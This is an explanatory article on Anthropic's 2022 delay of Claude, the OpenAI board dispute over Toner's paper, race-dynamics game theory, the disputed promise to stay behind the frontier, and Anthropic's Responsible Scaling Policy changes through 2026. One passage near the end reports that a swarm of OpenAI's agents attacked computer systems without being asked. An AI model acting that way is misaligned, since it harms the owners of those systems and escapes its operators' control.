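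The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman later that month, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury ruled on Musk's claims, which included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. It did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his directors in 2023, whether they were right to dismiss him, or whether Toner should have published the paper. Musk's side used the directors' testimony mainly to attack Altman's credibility. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, thought McCauley's remarks about the profit motive had no bearing on whether anyone had made promises to Musk.

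### How much the paper had to do with the dismissal

Early coverage gave the paper a large part in Altman's firing. Futurism, working from the Times report, described the argument over the paper as apparently the main cause. That conclusion is easy to draw because Altman confronted Toner over the paper and lost his job within weeks.

The sworn evidence suggests that the paper played a smaller role in Altman's dismissal. McCauley agreed to a list of six incidents that contributed to it. The list did not include the paper itself, and only one incident, the alleged remark about Toner's seat, was connected with it. Three others concerned safety reviews of OpenAI's models, one was the slow search for a safety specialist, and one was Altman's failure to tell the board before ChatGPT's release. In her testimony, Toner emphasized another complaint, that Altman had not been open about his interest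 in an OpenAI investment fund. Altman testified that he had held the position temporarily, for tax reasons, and received no money from it.

The four directors have an interest in describing a pattern, because dismissing a chief executive over a personal quarrel would look much worse. But if the quarrel was the real reason, Sutskever's vote is hard to explain. The outside directors could not have removed Altman without Sutskever, who disliked the paper and had supported removing Toner. His reasons for voting against Altman were about a year old, and he had set them out in a memo largely about Altman's treatment of his executives.

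The paper therefore set off the final conflict but probably did not cause the dismissal. Altman's alleged response to it was one cause among several, since directors who already doubted his word now believed they had caught him misquoting one of them. His response may also have affected the timing. Any outside director who feared losing Toner's vote had a reason to act while there were still enough votes, which could help explain the rush Sutskever described. But Toner said on the podcast that the directors were already seriously discussing dismissal when the dispute over her seat began. Without the paper, they would still have had Sutskever's memo and the votes to act on it.

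### Whether a director may publish such a comparison

Directors normally owe their organisation loyalty, and Toner, unlike an outsider, could question Altman directly, ask for documents and vote. If she thought OpenAI had been careless in releasing ChatGPT, the boardroom was the obvious place to argue it. Readers, including a regulator with an open investigation, may also give a director's published criticism extra weight because they assume she knows more than she can say. Praise for a competitor adds to the problem by raising doubts about her loyalty. OpenAI's lawyer pursued such doubts when questioning Sutskever, asking about Toner's past association with the funder Open Philanthropy and about Holden Karnofsky, who had been linked to it and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Sutskever knew only vaguely of Toner's association, and such a connection does not show that the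 paper was slanted.

The argument for Toner starts from OpenAI's status as a nonprofit. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified at the trial as Musk's paid expert, said that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. He did not address the paper. But if the mission is that AI should benefit everyone, a director can serve it by explaining how companies might avoid a dangerous race, even when the best example comes from a competitor. A commercial company's director would have far less room to do so. Toner was also a researcher whose job was to write about AI policy, which would have been hard if she were banned from discussing the industry's leading company. By her account, the board's standard for conflicts of interest ruled out close involvement with a competing developer, and working at a university does not count as that.

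A director who is loyal to the mission can still do harm by publishing, since a nonprofit that loses the trust of regulators or staff may be less able to pursue its mission. The 2018 term sheet does not settle the matter, because it establishes whom the directors serve but not how they should do so. Practice also varies among nonprofits, and some tolerate or even welcome public criticism from their own directors.

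On balance, Toner was entitled to publish, but she could have handled it better. Altman reportedly complained that the paper criticized OpenAI, praised a rival and came at a bad time. He did not accuse her of disclosing anything confidential. The comparison took up a small part of a long paper. Still, a director should warn the board before such a paper appears and state her role prominently in every version, including the summaries that policymakers are most likely to read. Altman was entitled to object and to ask the board to consider whether she should stay. If he had asked all the directors together, McCauley could have given her own view.

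## Later judgments of whether the restraint mattered, 2023 to 2026

Months before Altman and Toner argued over the comparison with Anthropic, people who worry about AI risk were debating whether the delay had done any good. Amodei has since defended the delay, though he sounded less sure of it in 2024 than in 2026.

### Why waiting alone could not prevent a race

Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that the decision resembled the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two prisoners can each betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both betray than if both stay silent. Amodei thought AI companies were in a similar position because the market rewards those that take risks.

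The table shows the problem with invented numbers. Anthropic's payoff comes first in each cell and its rival's second, and higher is better.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic waits** | 3, 3 (no race) | 0, 4 (race) |
| **Anthropic releases** | 4, 0 (race) | 1, 1 (race) |

If the rival waits, Anthropic gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If the rival releases, Anthropic gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. Releasing is better in both cases, and the rival faces the same choice, so both release and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting. Anthropic can't fix this alone, because if it waits and its rival doesn't, there is still a race and Anthropic starts behind.

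A company that cares about avoiding a race might wait anyway. Suppose avoiding a race is worth an extra 2 to Anthropic, so that it gets 5 when both companies wait, and let p be the chance that the rival waits. Waiting is worth 5p on average, and releasing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Waiting is better only if p is more than one half, so even a company that wants to avoid a race needs to think its rival will probably wait too for waiting to be the better choice. Anthropic knew it had rivals who might not wait. Amodei recalled in 2026, in remarks NDTV reported, that "a couple of other companies" could also see how powerful the models were.

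The same calculation applies to OpenAI, if its leaders also put some value on avoiding a race. Until November 2022 both companies were in effect waiting, each for its own reasons. Rumours of Anthropic's chatbot would have made OpenAI think Anthropic was less likely to keep waiting, and Anthropic had made no promise that might have reassured OpenAI.

But the table treats release as a single decision, although companies can reconsider it every week. A few months in which both companies wait may be worth having even if one of them then releases its model. Amodei claimed only this much in 2026, when he said that "probably the world gained a few months".

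### Three courses compared

The number of months the world gained depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had released Claude. If it had done so in late August 2022 and Claude had become as popular with the public as ChatGPT later did, the race would have begun about three months earlier.

The delay might also have gained more time if OpenAI had never heard rumours about Claude. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, which carries the Reuters report of June 2026, says OpenAI officials had once considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Without the rumours, they might have waited until then.

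| Course | First hugely popular chatbot | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude in late August 2022 | Claude, around September 2022 | About three months earlier |
| Anthropic waits, and rumours reach OpenAI | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | No difference |
| Anthropic waits, and rivals know nothing | OpenAI's assistant, around March 2023 | About three and a half months later |

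On these assumptions, the race would have started about six and a half months later with a secret delay than with an August release, and the leak lost more than half of that time. The table also supports the best argument of Anthropic's critics, that Anthropic sped the race up compared with never training Claude. Without Claude, OpenAI would have had no rumour to react to, so the race would again have begun around March.

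All of these dates are rough. Claude might have attracted few users if released in August, and the evidence for the March plan comes from four unnamed people. Another company could also have released a chatbot before March. If the first chatbot had run on GPT-4, it might have caused an even greater rush than ChatGPT did.

Readers of *Core views* had much the same argument online long before Reuters reported on the rumours. One commenter asked whether news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, and estimated a 30% chance that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in large part because someone saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Someone replied that even if OpenAI had felt this pressure, Anthropic could still have shown restraint, because it had not tried to get a public demonstration or product out first. The reply also ranked a developer's options by how much they speed up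 AI, from least to most: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors learn about, demonstrating it publicly, and releasing it. Another participant accepted the ranking but did not want to praise a company merely for avoiding the worst options.

Later reporting makes the commenter's guess look more than 30% likely, at least if a rumour counts as well as a demonstration. It does not refute the reply, because Anthropic gave up the chance to go first whether or not OpenAI heard about Claude. But the leak greatly reduced what holding back achieved.

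Amodei has since given a reason to doubt that the extra months were worth much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that slowing AI down had made "little sense" in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compared studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, researchers had even less to learn from the models of 2022, though safety research was the first reason Anthropic gave for holding Claude back.

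A short initial delay also doesn't give researchers more time with later, powerful models if those models still arrive at the same pace. The 2022 delay would have done so only if it had calmed the industry enough to slow every later step, and that did not happen.

### What the delay cost and earned

Perrigo wrote in 2024 that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but did not explain how he arrived at the figure. Amodei told him, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but added that it was "not totally clear-cut". In 2026 Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. Amodei has an interest in a high estimate, since a larger sacrifice reflects better on the company.

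Anthropic's finances in 2022 affected how easy and how risky it was to wait. In *Anthropic*, a November 2026 retrospective in Open magazine, Singh recalls that Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic in April 2022. That money probably made it easier to leave a finished product unsold that summer. FTX collapsed nineteen days before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic could no longer turn to one of its main backers for more money, just as a competitor was about to become famous with a similar product.

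According to Perrigo, many people in the AI safety community found Amodei more credible than Altman and others who had also warned that AI could be catastrophic, because Amodei had held Claude back. By mid-2024, Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion and employed about 500 people, and its reputation for caution had mostly survived.

The delay is hard to credit for the investment, since backers such as Amazon and Google had commercial reasons to want a stake in a leading developer. It more plausibly helped recruitment. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes joining Anthropic in October 2024 largely out of a belief that its people understood the risks of AI and would make sacrifices to avoid them. The letter does not mention the 2022 delay, but it shows that a reputation for making such sacrifices could attract staff.

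According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic took about three years to catch up with OpenAI, and the two companies' positions reversed in late 2025 after Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. In May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, and it seemed to have moved ahead of OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputes the comparison because Anthropic counts everything customers pay, including the share that later goes to partners such as Amazon and Google. OpenAI has told investors that this overstates Anthropic's revenue by billions, and Anthropic replies that it follows established accounting practice. In November the company priced its shares at $83 for its stock market listing, and Singh described it as a $1.5 trillion company.

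This success doesn't show that the delay did little harm to Anthropic's business. Anthropic caught up mainly by selling to businesses, while OpenAI still earned much of its revenue from consumers who paid for ChatGPT. OpenAI seems to have kept the consumer lead that Amodei thought he had given up. Singh suggests that Anthropic got around this problem by putting Claude into tools that people already used at work. If losing the consumer market pushed Anthropic towards business customers, the delay may eventually have helped it, but nobody could have counted on that in 2022. The recovery does show that a developer could let a competitor go first and survive, which was far from obvious when ChatGPT was gaining millions of users.

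### The disputed promise to stay behind the frontier

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which by some measures was the most capable model available to the public. The release surprised people who thought Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic.

Gwern Branwen, who later analysed the votes on OpenAI's board, had a similar impression from a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. Gwern recalled that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones to the public and catch up only after somebody else moved. Gwern thought the first two versions of Claude fitted this policy.

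Gwern's account is also evidence about the original decision. If it is accurate, then about a month before ChatGPT came out, Amodei was already describing a policy of waiting, so Anthropic did not invent the policy afterwards to explain why it was second. But Gwern made the account public only after Claude 3, and memories of a conversation can become more definite once its subject is controversial.

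When asked directly, Anthropic said it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it. One employee remembered the earlier strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models, and was sure that nobody had presented it as a commitment. Other employees reportedly said the company had for a time generally tried to stay behind the frontier.

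Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, or at least of benefiting from an uncorrected belief that it would not join a race. That belief had made engineers and donors who feared a race more willing to help the company. Critics also cited a leaked investor presentation, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch, as evidence that Anthropic had told investors one thing and its safety-minded supporters another. Gwern saw no necessary contradiction, because a company could build a large lead internally and still release only what matched its competitors.

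Some defenders thought Claude 3 had hardly advanced the frontier, because it did not do much better than the year-old GPT-4 except on one test of difficult science questions. This defence is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own answer that the model was noticeably ahead. A more sceptical observer thought that no company with hundreds of staff and billions in investment could have long kept a promise not to advance the frontier, and doubted that Anthropic had made one.

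Nobody has produced a written promise. *Core views* says only that Anthropic aims to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". Amodei said on a podcast that the company "shouldn't be racing ahead" and should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". These statements describe a general approach and set no limit that Claude 3 could have broken. Still, an early investor and a well-informed writer came away thinking there was a limit, and Anthropic seems to have done little to correct that impression before Claude 3. The evidence for a broken promise is therefore weak, but the complaint about ambiguity is fair, since the ambiguity was useful to Anthropic and led people to make decisions about money and careers.

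### Acting alone after 2023

By the time of Claude 3, Anthropic had a written policy that differed from its 2022 approach. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 based a model's required safeguards on how dangerous its abilities were. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model's abilities reached the next level.

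In 2022 and 2023, Anthropic held Claude back until competitors caught up. Under its later Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a competitor's progress did not justify releasing a dangerous model, even if the competitor's own models were dangerous. But the policy did not require Anthropic to wait for competitors, so it could release a model far ahead of theirs if the model had the required safeguards.

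Anthropic hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that governments would eventually turn it into law. On 24 February 2026 it published a third version of the RSP and its reasons for the change. Anthropic (2026) counted some successes, including similar policies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted within months, and new laws in California and New York that required developers to publish safety frameworks. It also said it had introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at reasonable cost.

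Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a danger threshold would give it strong evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. But it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. The tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Meanwhile, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to put in place some safeguards for future models, such as protection against theft by the most capable foreign intelligence services.

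Anthropic therefore divided its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) into two parts. One sets out what the company plans to do whatever others do, and the other what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of its own plans became public goals, which it described as less than hard commitments and on which it would openly grade itself. The policy also has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in version 3.4, issued in July.

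Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would not make the world safer while competitors pressed on. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and the reasoning is sound. But the dilemma already existed when Anthropic made the commitment in 2023, and people had trusted the company partly because it seemed willing to accept the disadvantage of stopping alone.

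Zarkesh, who left in 2026, describes a longer shift in Anthropic's aims. According to the letter, the company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. Zarkesh joined only in 2024 and so did not witness the early stages, but the order fits the public record. Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic justifies staying ahead by distrusting its competitors, which gives it a motive to keep distrusting them. In the example above, a company that always puts p below one half would never choose to wait.

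In September 2026, Amodei changed his position on slowing down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He wanted all leading developers to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic would take only the first step alone, by giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Limits on the speed of development would need agreement among companies in democratic countries, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. An attempt at agreement with authoritarian states would come later. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed the call.

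Anthropic took a similar position in the filing for its stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company would accept the evaluators but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

A month later Anthropic did slow down somewhat on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its work on security and alignment was not going well enough. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists other steps the company took alone. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its systems for detecting misuse, and it was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. It would also wait 14 days after training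 any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on better models.

Six weeks is shorter than the 2022 delay, though Amodei called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This time competitors learned of the delay, its purpose and its earliest end date while it was happening. Amodei also asked Congress for a law that would require every frontier developer, among other things, to assess the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.
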